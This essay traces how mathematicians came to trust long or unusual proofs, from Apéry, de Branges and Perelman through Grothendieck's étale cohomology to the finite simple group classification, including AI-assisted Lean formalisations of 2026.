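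Apéry had an explicit formula for a(n) as a sum of terms b(n, k) for k = 0, 1, …, n. Each b(n, k) is the square of a product of two binomial coefficients, so a(n) is obviously a whole number. For example, a(2) = 1 + 36 + 36 = 73. Part of the readers' task was to show that these sums obey the recurrence for every n.

For n = 1 the recurrence says that 8a(2) − 117a(1) + a(0) = 0. If you split this expression according to k, the pieces are −108, −180 and 288, which do add up to zero. To show that the pieces cancel for every n, one needs a second quantity:

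B(n, k) = 4(2n + 1)(k(2k + 1) − (2n + 1)²) × b(n, k)

The piece for each k is B(n, k) − B(n, k − 1), so when you add the pieces, every B cancels. Finding B is hard, but once it is written down, a reader can confirm the identity with ordinary algebra. Mathematicians now call this technique creative telescoping, and computers can use it to find such formulas.

Beukers found a much shorter proof within a few months of the lecture. For each n, he wrote down a double integral that equals 2(a(n) × ζ(3) − c(n)). For n = 1 it is 10ζ(3) − 12, or about 0.02. The integral shows directly that the difference is positive and how fast it shrinks, so the proof does not need the recurrence, which the audience had found the hardest part to believe. *Tweaking the Beukers Integrals In Search of More Miraculous Irrationality Proofs* (2021) calls Beukers's proof "a breath of fresh air" for the many people who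 had found Apéry's ad hoc and too complicated. The two proofs involve the same approximations, so they are not entirely independent.

Much later, computers checked both versions. Eberl (2019), in *The Irrationality of ζ(3)*, formalised Beukers's proof, and Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote formalised one close to Apéry's. While revising their paper, Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote noticed that the theorem statement in their code had contained a typing error for years, a single equals sign where it needed two. As written, the statement meant only that the sequence of partial sums 1, 1 + 1/8, … is not literally the same as a constant sequence, which is trivial. The proof underneath was of the right theorem.

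### De Branges and the Leningrad seminar

The Bieberbach conjecture is about functions f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … that are defined for complex numbers z inside the circle of radius 1 and never take the same value twice. In 1916 Ludwig Bieberbach proved that the size of a₂ is at most 2 and conjectured that the size of aₙ is at most n for every n. The function z/(1 − z)² = z + 2z² + 3z³ + … reaches this limit for every n. By the start of 1984, mathematicians had proved the conjecture only as far as a₆.

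That year de Branges, a professor at Purdue University, announced a proof for all n. The proof was part of a book manuscript of several hundred pages, written in terms of operator theory, which most specialists in the conjecture did not use. He also had a record of mistaken announcements. In 1964 he and James Rovnyak had announced a solution to another famous problem, about invariant subspaces, which they had to withdraw. A specialist who received the manuscript could reasonably expect to spend months on it and find an error.

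The last step of the argument was much easier to test than the rest. De Branges had reduced the problem to showing that certain polynomials are never negative when x is between 0 and 1. One of those needed for a₄ is 1 − 2.4x + 1.5x². Its lowest value is 0.04, at x = 0.8. Each further coefficient needs its own set of polynomials. De Branges asked a colleague at Purdue, the numerical analyst Walter Gautschi, to test them by computer, and Gautschi found no failure for roughly the first 30 coefficients.

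This was a demanding test, since a minimum of 0.04 leaves little room for error. If the rest of the argument was sound, the computation also extended the conjecture from a₆ to about a₃₀, but it could not cover every n. Gautschi asked Richard Askey, an expert on polynomials of this type, whether he knew of a general result. Askey recognised the inequality needed for the last step as a theorem that he and George Gasper had published eight years earlier, in 1976. *Dick and Liz Askey's visit to U.S.S.R. in 1987* (2026) describes the inequality as a crucial step in de Branges's proof.

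De Branges visited Leningrad in the spring of 1984, and the geometric function theory seminar at the Steklov Institute agreed to hear his proof of the Bieberbach conjecture. One of its members, Isaak Milin, had formulated a conjecture in 1971 that implies Bieberbach's, and de Branges's argument proved Milin's conjecture. The seminar worked through the proof with him, corrected some minor mistakes and found that most of the operator theory was unnecessary.

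The core of the proof used a method that the seminar knew well. In 1923 Charles Loewner had proved the conjecture for a₃ by placing the function in a continuously changing family and following its coefficients. De Branges followed a weighted sum of quantities derived from the coefficients. He chose the weights so that the inequality for the polynomials guarantees that this sum moves in only one direction.

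The version de Branges published in 1985 has 16 pages. *On the De Branges theorem* cites an eight-page version that Carl FitzGerald and Christian Pommerenke published the same year. Lenard Weinstein gave another short proof in 1991. It looked different, but Pavel Todorov and Herbert Wilf found that its central functions were the same as de Branges's.

Members of a seminar can stop the author at the first step they do not follow, while a referee who gets stuck writes a question and may wait weeks for a reply. The members soon find out whether the author checked a missing detail or never thought about it. They can also translate the argument into their own language, which gives later readers something shorter to check. But this works only if the author can answer in terms the others accept, and a week of discussions about Mochizuki's proof in Kyoto in 2018 ended without agreement.

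### Perelman's three preprints

Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 whether the three-dimensional sphere is the only finite three-dimensional space without a boundary in which every loop can shrink to a point. From 1982 Richard Hamilton tried to answer this with the Ricci flow, an equation that changes the shape of a space and tends to even out its curvature, much as heat spreads through metal. A round three-dimensional sphere shrinks until it vanishes, with the square of its radius falling by 4 per unit of time. Less regular spaces can develop thin necks that pinch off before the flow has evened them out. Hamilton planned to stop the flow just before a neck pinched off, cut the neck, cap the ends and continue, but he could not rule out some kinds of pinching that would have made the plan fail.

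Perelman, who worked in St Petersburg, posted three preprints of 39, 22 and 7 pages between November 2002 and July 2003. In them he announced a proof of the Poincaré conjecture and of William Thurston's more general geometrization conjecture, which describes all finite three-dimensional spaces. He never submitted them to a journal. Kleiner and Lott, in *Notes on Perelman's papers*, call the proofs "concise and, at times, sketchy".

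Near the start of the first preprint, *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, Perelman defined a quantity that never decreases under the flow and used it to rule out one of the kinds of pinching that had blocked Hamilton. Specialists could check this part without reading the rest, and it was an important theorem even if the rest failed. In the spring of 2003, Perelman lectured at MIT and Stony Brook and answered detailed questions.

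The third preprint gave readers another way to divide the work. In it Perelman argued that if every loop in the original space can shrink to a point, the flow with its cuts ends after a finite time, with nothing left. This was enough for Poincaré's conjecture, so readers interested only in that could skip the analysis of flows that never end, which is needed for the geometrization conjecture.

Three teams wrote out the details, and all had produced long texts by the summer of 2006. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted notes online as they went along. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a paper of more than 300 pages. John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book, *Ricci Flow and the Poincare Conjecture*. In it they describe seminars at MIT and Princeton where students took notes, and a workshop in Princeton in the late summer of 2004 that they attended with Kleiner and Lott and that went through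 the second preprint in detail.

The three teams' checks were not independent. Morgan and Tian say they consulted Kleiner and Lott's notes "countless times", and Cao and Zhu later acknowledged that some of their text came from those notes. A mistake in the notes could have misled all three teams. But each team had to write a continuous argument that others could read, and it is harder to pass over a difficult step when writing than when only reading.

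Kleiner and Lott found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in the preprints, but no serious problems, by which they meant problems that Perelman's own methods could not fix. There was no second proof, so the same reading settled both that the statement was true and that Perelman's proof was essentially correct.

### What persuaded people to read

These cases differ more in how soon the reading began than in how long it took. Birch started on Heegner's paper 14 years after it appeared and needed less than two years, including the time he spent learning the theory from Weber. Cohen and his colleagues started on Apéry's proof almost at once.

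In the three quicker cases, readers could make a useful check before committing much time. They could calculate a few of Apéry's fractions, test de Branges's polynomials or read the opening part of Perelman's first preprint. None of these checks came close to establishing the whole result, but each would probably have exposed a careless author, so a success made the next month of work more likely to be worthwhile.

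Nobody seems to have made such a check for Heegner, although a reader could have calculated x and y for the six known fields and seen that they were whole numbers every time. Testing the conclusion did not help readers judge Heegner's argument. Stark's early calculations showed that the discriminant of a tenth field would need about ten million digits, which only made such a field hard to believe in.

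It also mattered whether anyone already knew the methods. Perelman built on 20 years of work on the Ricci flow, and the Leningrad seminar knew both Loewner's method and Milin's conjecture. Heegner's methods were old, but by 1952 hardly anyone remembered them. He was also poorly placed to explain them, because he had no university post and had been seriously ill around 1950, probably with a stroke. De Branges and Perelman travelled to meet the people who could judge their work.

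An author's reputation affects how soon experts read a difficult proof closely. Perelman had solved a well-known problem, the soul conjecture, in a four-page paper in 1994, so geometers had reason to think that another short argument of his would hold up. Patterson suspects that leading German mathematicians would have put more effort into Heegner's paper if he had been an established figure. It is hard to say how much reputation mattered on its own, because Perelman's work also used familiar methods and was partly checked early on.

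De Branges's later career offers a closer comparison, because the author is the same. In 2004 he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Purdue issued a press release about it. Few specialists read the manuscript, even though he had already been right about a famous conjecture against most people's expectations. They had no equivalent of Gautschi's test or Askey's theorem, and no seminar worked through it. Brian Conrey and Xian-Jin Li had also given evidence against his general approach in 2000, when they showed that conditions he had hoped to use do not hold for the Riemann zeta function. The formal proof of November 2026 settled that the hypothesis is true, but not whether de Branges's argument works.

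## Grothendieck's frameworks: acceptance through teaching and use

Alexander Grothendieck (1928–2014) expected his readers to relearn a whole subject, whereas Heegner's had to learn one old textbook. Between the late 1950s and 1970, he and his collaborators rewrote the foundations of algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that polynomial equations define. Few people outside his circle could have read the result from beginning to end. Mathematicians came to trust it over about fifteen years, as it was used to solve problems they already cared about and a generation of students learned its language.

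### Counting points on a curve

The main test was a set of conjectures linking number theory to topology, which André Weil published in 1949. Weil also sketched a strategy for proving them. According to McLarty's *The Rising Sea* (2003), Jean-Pierre Serre took up the project around 1953 and soon recruited Grothendieck.

A small example of what Weil had in mind is counting the solutions of y² = x³ − x where x and y are remainders after division by 5, so that 3 × 4 = 12 counts as 2. If x is 0, 1 or 4, the right side is 0 and y must be 0. If x is 2, the right side is 1 and y can be 1 or 4. If x is 3, the right side is 4 and y can be 2 or 3. That makes seven solutions, and geometers add a point at infinity for a total of eight.

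The five remainders form a field, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Larger fields with 25, 125 and more elements contain this one, and the equation has more solutions there. One formula gives all the counts. Choose α and β so that their product is 5 and 5 + 1 − (α + β) is the first count, 8. This makes them −1 + 2i and −1 − 2i. The number of points over the field with 5ⁿ elements is then

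5ⁿ + 1 − αⁿ − βⁿ

For n = 2, α² + β² = −6, so the formula gives 25 + 1 + 6 = 32. A direct count agrees. The original five values of x still give seven solutions, 12 of the 20 new values give two each, and the point at infinity brings the total to 32.

The formula also limits how much a count can differ from the number of elements in the field plus one. Both α and β have size √5, so the first count could differ from 6 by at most 2√5, or about 4.5. In general, the limit for a curve of this kind over a field with p elements is 2√p. Over the field with 125 elements, the limit is about 22.4, and the actual count of 104 differs from 126 by 22.

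Mathematicians had already proved all this for curves. Weil conjectured that something similar holds for smooth shapes of any dimension. A finite list of numbers like α and β should determine every count, and the size of each number in the list should be a power of the square root of the number of elements. The list should also match the holes in the corresponding shape over the complex numbers. For y² = x³ − x, the complex solutions form the surface of a doughnut, which has two independent loops, one for α and one for β.

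Weil's strategy starts from the map that raises every coordinate to its fifth power. This map fixes exactly the points with coordinates in the five-element field. Topologists can count fixed points from the map's effect on cohomology, a set of algebraic data about a shape's holes. In the example the calculation is 1 − (α + β) + 5 = 8, where 1 comes from the single connected piece, α + β from the loops and 5 from the surface as a whole. But the solutions over a finite field are isolated points with no visible loops, so the usual definition of cohomology was no help and mathematicians had to find another.

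### Schemes and étale cohomology

Grothendieck first broadened the idea of a shape. Earlier geometers studied the solutions of equations in a chosen number system. A scheme also keeps track of the equations, so x = 0 and x² = 0 give different schemes although they have the same solution. One can build a scheme from any commutative ring, which is a system with addition, subtraction and a multiplication in which order does not matter. The integers, for example, give a space with one point for each prime and one extra point. The number 12 acts as a function on this space. Its value at each prime is the remainder when 12 is divided by that prime, so it is zero at 2 and 3.

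The equation y² = x³ − x defines a single scheme that contains the curve over the five-element field and also determines the doughnut-shaped surface over the complex numbers. Such schemes gave Weil's link between point counts and holes a natural setting.

Topologists usually study a space through its open subsets, but a scheme has too few of them to reveal its loops. Grothendieck developed an idea of Serre's and used étale maps instead. These cover part of a space, possibly several times over, without folding or branching. For example, the squaring map covers every point of the complex plane except zero twice, since every nonzero number has two square roots. If you go once around zero and follow one square root continuously, you end at the other. The coverings therefore contain information about loops, and étale cohomology can extract it even for schemes in which no loops can be drawn.

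### Why established geometers resisted

Grothendieck's definition of cohomology shows what made his work hard to read. In 1955 Serre used an explicit procedure, which covers a space with patches and compares functions where the patches overlap. Three years later Grothendieck insisted that, for technical reasons, this procedure should not be the definition (quoted in McLarty 2011). He defined cohomology by general properties that applied in many subjects. One proof could then serve for several theories, but a reader might go through hundreds of pages without seeing a curve. McLarty writes in *The Rising Sea* that Serre created concise tools that Grothendieck and his coworkers "simplified into thousands of pages of category theory".

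Many geometers had also just learned the earlier foundations that Weil published in 1946. The geometer Miles Reid recalls in his textbook *Undergraduate Algebraic Geometry* that people who had spent much of their lives mastering them suffered rejection and humiliation. Reid had little patience for studying categories for their own sake, but he excused Grothendieck, whose use of them "was very successful in solving problems" (quoted by McLarty).

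In his memoir *Récoltes et Semailles*, Grothendieck describes the idea of a scheme as childishly simple and says that for years many of his learned colleagues did not take it seriously. Carl Ludwig Siegel, a leading number theorist, wrote to Louis Mordell in 1964 that mathematics would perish before the end of the century if the trend towards abstraction continued. Siegel was reacting to a book by Serge Lang, but his complaint applied at least as well to Grothendieck's work.

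Even Serre had reservations about Grothendieck's method of building large general theories. In a 1986 letter in *Grothendieck-Serre Correspondence*, first published in 2001, he told Grothendieck that the method had clearly worked in algebraic geometry, but that its value for number theory was much less clear. These critics doubted that the new language was worth learning, but none of them pointed to a false theorem. Such doubts are hard to overcome except by solving problems.

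### Dwork, Grothendieck and Deligne

In 1960 Bernard Dwork solved the first part of Weil's problem without the new language. He proved that a finite list of numbers determines all the counts, using a form of calculus in which a number is small if a high power of p divides it. By the mid-1960s Grothendieck, working with Michael Artin, Jean-Louis Verdier and others, had proved the same result with étale cohomology. They had also proved that the list has a symmetry Weil had predicted.

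The second proof added little certainty about Dwork's theorem, but it was good evidence for étale cohomology because it reproduced a result that mathematicians had already proved by an unrelated method. It also explained where the numbers come from, because each one belongs to a hole of a particular dimension.

That left the conjecture about the sizes of the numbers. Grothendieck hoped to deduce it from further statements called the standard conjectures. In 1974 his former student Pierre Deligne published a proof that did not need them. Deligne relied on étale cohomology throughout, but he also adapted a method that Robert Rankin had used in 1939 to study Ramanujan's function τ. Ramanujan had conjectured in 1916 that the size of τ(p) is at most 2p^(11/2) for every prime p. For example, τ(2) is −24, and the bound for p = 2 is about 90.5. Deligne had already shown that Ramanujan's conjecture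 would follow from Weil's, so his proof established both.

### Seminars, volumes and textbooks

From 1960 to 1969 Grothendieck ran a seminar at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris. The participants wrote up the talks in a series of volumes called SGA. Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné also wrote a systematic treatise, EGA, which reached four of its thirteen planned chapters. The fourth part of SGA, which introduces étale cohomology, is 1,500 pages long.

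Grothendieck gave his students parts of the theory to develop for their theses. Each student had to prove new results in the theory's language and explain them to others who used it. This took longer than the Leningrad seminar's work on a single proof, but it produced people who could teach the theory.

Some of the written proofs were published late. SGA 5, the volume on the formula for counting fixed points, came out only in 1977, more than ten years after the seminar and three years after Deligne's proof. That year Deligne also published a shorter book, SGA 4½, which included its own proof of the formula and let people use étale cohomology without working through the dense earlier volumes. Robin Hartshorne's *Algebraic Geometry*, also from 1977, made schemes a standard graduate subject, and its hundreds of exercises included results that had once circulated in a Paris seminar.

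### Whether the proofs need universes

To handle all objects of a given kind at once, SGA 4 assumes that universes exist. These are sets so large that no ordinary construction on their members leads outside them. Their existence does not follow from ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem builds on Grothendieck's geometry, so logicians asked whether the theorem needs an axiom beyond ZFC.

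In April 1999, contributors to a mailing list argued about whether Wiles's proof depended on universes. Friedman (1999), in *report from expert*, passed on an unnamed specialist's opinion that nothing in Wiles's references leads back to universes. Colin McLarty replied that following the citations does lead back to them. Shipman (1999), in *Call for help from number theorists*, observed that both could be right, because a book can use universes for some theorems but not for the ones Wiles needed. Shipman asked for a chain of exact statements instead of a chain of citations. In *FLT and ZFC, again*, another anonymous specialist explained that Grothendieck set up the whole formalism with universes because he could not know in the 1960s how much generality later work would need.

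McLarty eventually concluded that the published proofs use universes but do not need them. According to a talk abstract reproduced in *Fermat's Last Theorem question*, even the more cautious references use far stronger set theory than number theory requires. In 2011 McLarty rebuilt the general machinery in finite order arithmetic, a much weaker system that allows whole numbers, sets of whole numbers, sets of those sets, and so on for any finite number of levels. He concentrated on the parts of SGA 4 where large sets enter, rather than going through it theorem by theorem, and judged that most of the rest is algebra that requires only modest logical assumptions. Wheeler (2023), in *Andrew Wiles’ Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, presents this as the result people expected.

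It is less clear how weak the axioms can be and still prove Fermat's Last Theorem. When McLarty (2010) surveyed the question in *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?*, nobody knew whether the ordinary axioms for whole numbers suffice. The formal proof of 2026 does not answer this by itself, because Lean's logic has universes built in.

### The anabelian conjectures

Grothendieck left the institute in 1970 but went on writing. *Unpublished Mathematical Texts*, an online archive, lists the 500-page manuscript *Pursuing Stacks* (1983) and a long work on Galois theory that the archive's editors have only partly typed. No seminar worked through these texts as they appeared. Instead, other mathematicians tried to prove individual conjectures from them.

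The best-known success came from "Esquisse d'un programme", a 1984 research proposal in which Grothendieck outlined what he called anabelian geometry. The fundamental group of a space records its loops and how they combine. For a curve defined over the rational numbers, an algebraic version of this group also records how the symmetries of the algebraic numbers act on the curve's coverings. Grothendieck conjectured that for most curves this information determines the curve completely.

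Loops alone do not determine the curve, since removing four points from a sphere gives the same group of loops wherever the points were. In 1990 Hiroaki Nakamura proved that the group together with the extra symmetries determines the positions of the missing points, apart from changes of coordinates. Akio Tamagawa extended this to other curves with missing points, and Shinichi Mochizuki proved it for complete curves and then in a stronger form, published in 1999. The conjecture covers only "anabelian" curves, whose groups of loops are far from commutative, so it excludes the complete curve y² = x³ − x, whose group of loops is commutative.

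Specialists accepted these proofs as correct, which settled the conjecture for curves. The proofs were also a reason to take Mochizuki seriously when he announced his later theory, which is still disputed.

### A question with the answer no

Some of Grothendieck's other ideas did not succeed. In an ordinary finite group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. SGA 3 contains the question of whether the same is true of finite group schemes, which are families of group-like objects. Deligne proved it when the order of combination does not matter, and Torti's *Lagrange's theorem for a class of finite flat group schemes* added a new case where the order does matter.

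In July 2026, OpenAI's model Sol found a group scheme of order 4 for which the rule fails. By Deligne's theorem, this group scheme must be noncommutative. Every ordinary group with four elements is commutative, so there is no analogous example in elementary algebra.

In a blog post quoted at length in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (skybrian, 2026), Kevin Buzzard wrote that a colleague sent him a 12-page argument, and he replied that he was not reading informal mathematics written by AI. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line Lean file written by Anthropic's model Fable. In less than five minutes he confirmed that the file stated a counterexample using only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and that Lean accepted the proof. Buzzard had once spent a week working on the question. Grothendieck had asked it without assuming an answer in his own proofs, so the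 counterexample did not undermine them.

### The standard conjectures in 2026

The standard conjectures, which Deligne had avoided, date from around 1964. They concern algebraic cycles, which are combinations of smaller shapes inside a given one, all defined by polynomial equations. One conjecture is that certain maps between cohomology groups come from cycles. Another is that two ways of deciding whether cycles are equivalent give the same answer. A third concerns the signs of certain intersection numbers.

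Grothendieck wanted the standard conjectures as the basis for motives, a common source for the different cohomology theories. *Motive Theory Hidden in Karaji-Pascal Triangle* (2026) quotes his view that proving them, along with solving one other problem, was "the most urgent task in algebraic geometry". Uwe Jannsen later proved one of the main structural properties of motives without assuming them.

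The conjectures remain open in general. *Incidence equivalence, a survey* (2026) notes that the conjecture about maps is unproved even over the complex numbers, where the one about signs is a theorem. *Algebraic cycles on some Fano varieties. Part II* (November 2026) assumes the conjecture about maps for the shapes it studies.

Two papers made progress on abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of the curve y² = x³ − x. In August, *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds over finite fields* (Broe 2026) completed the proof of the standard conjectures for all four-dimensional abelian varieties. It did so by proving a new case of the Tate conjecture, which predicts which cohomology classes of a variety over a finite field come from cycles. In September, *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* (Li 2026) extended Broe's case to all powers of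 abelian varieties of dimension up to four.

A much larger step may follow from an earlier theorem of Milne's, which he recalls in *The Tate and Standard Conjectures for Certain Abelian Varieties* (2021). If the Hodge conjecture holds for all complex abelian varieties with CM, meaning those with a particularly large set of symmetries, then the standard conjectures hold for every abelian variety over a finite field. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists an OpenAI preprint entitled "The rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties". If the preprint proves the Hodge conjecture for all of these varieties, the standard conjectures for abelian varieties over finite fields follow by Milne's theorem.

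Sun (2026) announced a short proof of the Tate conjecture for all smooth projective varieties over finite fields on 24 November, in *The Tate Conjecture in Positive Characteristic*. The argument depends on showing that a certain construction commutes with an infinite limit. Such constructions often don't, so a referee would probably start there. The preliminaries also wrongly state that every perfect field has cohomological dimension at most 1. The rational numbers are a counterexample, but the statement is true for finite fields, which are the ones the proof is about, so the error is little evidence against the main step.

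### What successful use can detect

Each application of Grothendieck's framework tests part of it. If étale cohomology had the wrong definition, the formula for counting fixed points should sooner or later give a wrong number for some curve, and counting the points directly on a small curve could expose the error. Dwork's theorem and the computed values of τ provided further checks from outside the framework. Outside checks matter because methods can be productive for decades and still lead to false theorems, as those of the Italian school of geometers did.

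Using a theorem is much more likely to expose a false statement than a faulty proof of a true one. If a lemma is true, everything people correctly deduce from it is also true, even if its published proof is wrong. A false lemma can also go unnoticed if people apply it only in cases where it holds, and many applications of the central theorems may never involve a minor lemma.

In late 2024, mathematicians using Lean to write the foundations of crystalline cohomology, another theory that Grothendieck began, found a faulty proof in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby. The proof of a lemma did not work because Roby had misquoted one of his own earlier results, and the standard construction of the theory depended on that paper. Buzzard reported at the time that people expected the theory to survive, since decades of use would have exposed a serious fault. The theory did survive, and specialists found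 another proof of what it needed, but decades of successful use had not exposed Roby's mistake.

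## Proofs too long for one reader: finite simple groups and Almgren's regularity theorem

The classification of the finite simple groups was hard to read because of its length, whereas Grothendieck's work was hard because readers first had to learn its language. A trained group theorist could work through any one of the papers in the classification, but there were more than 500 of them. The people who proved it divided up the work, and each relied on results that others had proved. Frederick Almgren proved his theorem about surfaces of least area alone, but hardly anyone read his manuscript to the end. In both cases, other mathematicians rewrote the proof to make it easier to trust.

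### The list of simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a member of the collection, and every transformation can be undone by a member of the collection. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Most finite groups break down into smaller ones, and those that don't are called simple. The cube's group breaks down into four simple groups, with 2, 2, 2 and 3 elements. The 60 rotations that leave a regular icosahedron looking the same form a simple group.

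The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, described in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), an announcement by the AI theorem-proving company Axiom. The list contains the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups (the even rearrangements of five or more objects), sixteen infinite families of "Lie type" built over finite fields, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, and the largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53.

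Most of the difficulty is in proving that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Axiom puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Others have estimated 10,000 pages, since the total depends on which papers they count.

### How the work was divided

In 1954 Richard Brauer urged group theorists to study a simple group through its involutions, the elements that undo themselves when applied a second time. The centraliser of an involution is the set of elements that commute with it, and mathematicians can often identify the whole group from it. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of elements. Each of these groups therefore contains an involution, so Brauer's approach applies to all of them.

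The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some simple groups are missing from the list, and let G be the smallest. Any smaller simple group found inside G is then on the list, so its properties are known. The proof splits into cases according to the structure of G. Different authors handled different cases and showed in each that G was on the list after all.

This plan let many people work at once, but the cases had to cover every possible G, and the papers relied on facts about the known groups that others had worked out. A referee who found nothing wrong in any one paper could still miss an omitted case or an error in one of those facts.

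One such mistake concerned the sporadic group M₂₂, which can appear inside a larger group as a "cover", an enlarged version of itself. In 1966 Nicholas Burgoyne and Paul Fong calculated that its largest cover has 3 times as many elements as M₂₂. They corrected this to 6 times in 1968, and in 1979 Pierre Mazet showed that it is 12 times. Because of the wrong value, the classification left out a case. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon with repairing this in 2008.

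### The missing quasithin case

Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the classification was complete, but one large case, the quasithin groups, was unfinished. These groups roughly resemble groups of small matrices over fields whose size is a power of 2. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them, but he never finished or published the manuscript.

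Jean-Pierre Serre said in a 2003 interview that he had argued about the quasithin case with group theorists for years. They told him that it wasn't a gap, just something nobody had written up. Serre thought that was the same as a gap, and he was right in that no adequate argument for the step existed. An unknown quasithin group would have been missing from the list, and larger simple groups containing it could have been missing too, since the other cases assumed that all smaller simple groups were known.

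Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a new 1,221-page proof. Mathematicians had already been using the classification in their own work for two decades. Nobody had found a new sporadic group since the mid-1970s, which was some evidence for the classification, but people had less reason to search once they believed the list was complete.

Many specialists had known about Mason's manuscript, but outsiders had no accurate account of its state. A mathematician who cited the classification in 1990 was relying on Gorenstein's announcement, which depended on Mason's unfinished work.

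In 2005 Aschbacher wrote that a proof of this length almost certainly contained errors, but that any single error could almost certainly be corrected easily. He concluded that the theorem was very probably true.

### Rewriting the proof before its authors retired

Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had begun a second-generation proof in 1982. They wanted a single continuous account, with one set of conventions and an explicit list of the outside results they assumed, which lets readers see exactly what they have to take on trust. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein died, and ten had been published by 2023, with more planned. The proof uses Aschbacher and Smith's theorem for the quasithin groups.

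Like the three teams' accounts of Perelman's proof, this rewriting is weaker evidence than an independent proof, but it lets the authors reorganise the argument so that fewer separate papers have to fit together.

They were also short of time. Many younger mathematicians had moved to other subjects once the main problem seemed solved, and the people who knew the original proof were growing old. In 2015 *Scientific American* described the project as a race to rescue the proof. The original papers were written for readers who knew which omitted steps were routine. Once those readers were gone, experts might be unable to follow the papers, as had happened with Heegner's.

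### The formal proof of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 Axiom released a formal proof of the whole classification, about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Its engineers and mathematicians had spent 24 days directing dozens of AI agents. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project follows the first-generation proof and lists 715 papers and books.

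Lean is especially useful for a proof assembled from so many sources. Nie and colleagues, who had separately formalised part of the classification over about seven months, found that authors sometimes use the same name for different objects, or switch between two definitions without explaining why they are equivalent. A human reader can overlook these problems, but Lean accepts a theorem from one part of the proof in another only if it applies to the same objects, so somebody has to prove that the definitions match.

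Axiom found 34 significant departures from the published record, as well as many misprints and dropped conditions. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Every finite group has a largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, called its odd core. A subgroup is normal if the rest of the group maps it to itself. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that a group is unbalanced if the odd core of some involution's centraliser does not lie inside the odd core of the whole group.

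For example, the group of even rearrangements of seven objects is unbalanced. The involution that swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 has a centraliser of 24 elements, whose odd core consists of the three rotations of 5, 6 and 7, including the identity. The whole group is simple, so its own odd core contains only the identity. With five objects, the centraliser has only four elements and its odd core is trivial. Since the proof identifies groups from their centralisers, group theorists needed to know exactly when centralisers could contain these extra odd pieces.

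The 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem relied on an assertion that Axiom disproved with counterexamples. Axiom also supplied a new proof of the theorem, so the classification is true, but its original proof was wrong at an important point for 40 years.

Aschbacher's prediction held up fairly well. All 34 problems could be repaired, though the Unbalanced Group Theorem was not easy to correct. His reasoning works only if each error is very unlikely to be fatal. If each of the 34 had an independent 1% chance of being fatal, there would be a 29% chance that at least one was.

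### Who has checked the definitions

A reader who trusts Lean no longer has to trust a hundred group theorists that the proof is correct, but still has to understand the statement being proved. That statement must define every group on the list of finite simple groups, and most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib. Axiom proved a version of the statement in Tau Ceti, a library where people write the plans and review criteria, and AI systems write and review the code.

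In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a Xena blog post of 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom proved it.

This is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If a wrong definition had left a sporadic group off the list, the statement would be false, and Lean should not accept a proof of it. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the claim that every simple group is on the list would still be true, though weaker.

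Axiom's definition of the Monster has had an outside check. Popov and Rastelli's *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) constructs the moonshine module, an algebraic object whose symmetry group mathematicians already knew to be the Monster, and proves that this symmetry group is the one Axiom calls the Monster. A wrong definition would very probably have made this proof impossible. A related project, Guu's *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), also connects the two bodies of code. Both projects used the definition in Axiom's repository, so they do not directly check the one in Tau Ceti.

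Making the connection took work even though nothing was wrong. Popov and Rastelli had first copied Axiom's definitions, changing only the names, but Lean treated the copies as different objects. They could not apply Axiom's theorem until they used the originals.

A month before Axiom's release, Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, described separate constructions of fifteen sporadic groups, not including the Monster, and proved their sizes and that they are simple. Höhn's work does not check Axiom's or Tau Ceti's definitions, but it suggests an efficient way to do so. If the classification is true, no two different simple groups have the same size, apart from some known pairs that do not involve sporadic groups. To check the definition of a sporadic group, it would therefore be enough to prove that it gives a simple group of the right size.

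Guu doubts that users can repeat such checks every time a library changes, and expects them to rely on trusted maintainers. Users would still be trusting other people, but only to check 5,600 lines of definitions, which a few specialists could read, instead of 43.1 million lines of proof, which nobody could.

### Almgren's 1,728 pages

Almgren studied surfaces that have the least possible area for a given boundary, as soap films roughly do. He wanted to know how large such a surface's singular set, the points where it is not smooth, could be. In the early 1980s he circulated a 1,728-page typescript proving that an area-minimising surface of dimension m has a singular set of dimension at most m − 2, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. The proof appeared as a book of more than 900 pages in 2000, three years after he died. Specialists accepted and cited the theorem, but few had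 read the whole proof.

A simple example shows that the bound cannot be improved. If z and w are complex numbers, the equation w² = z³ describes a two-dimensional surface in four-dimensional space. The surface minimises area and has one singular point, at zero. Each nonzero z gives two values of w, so the surface has two sheets, which meet at zero.

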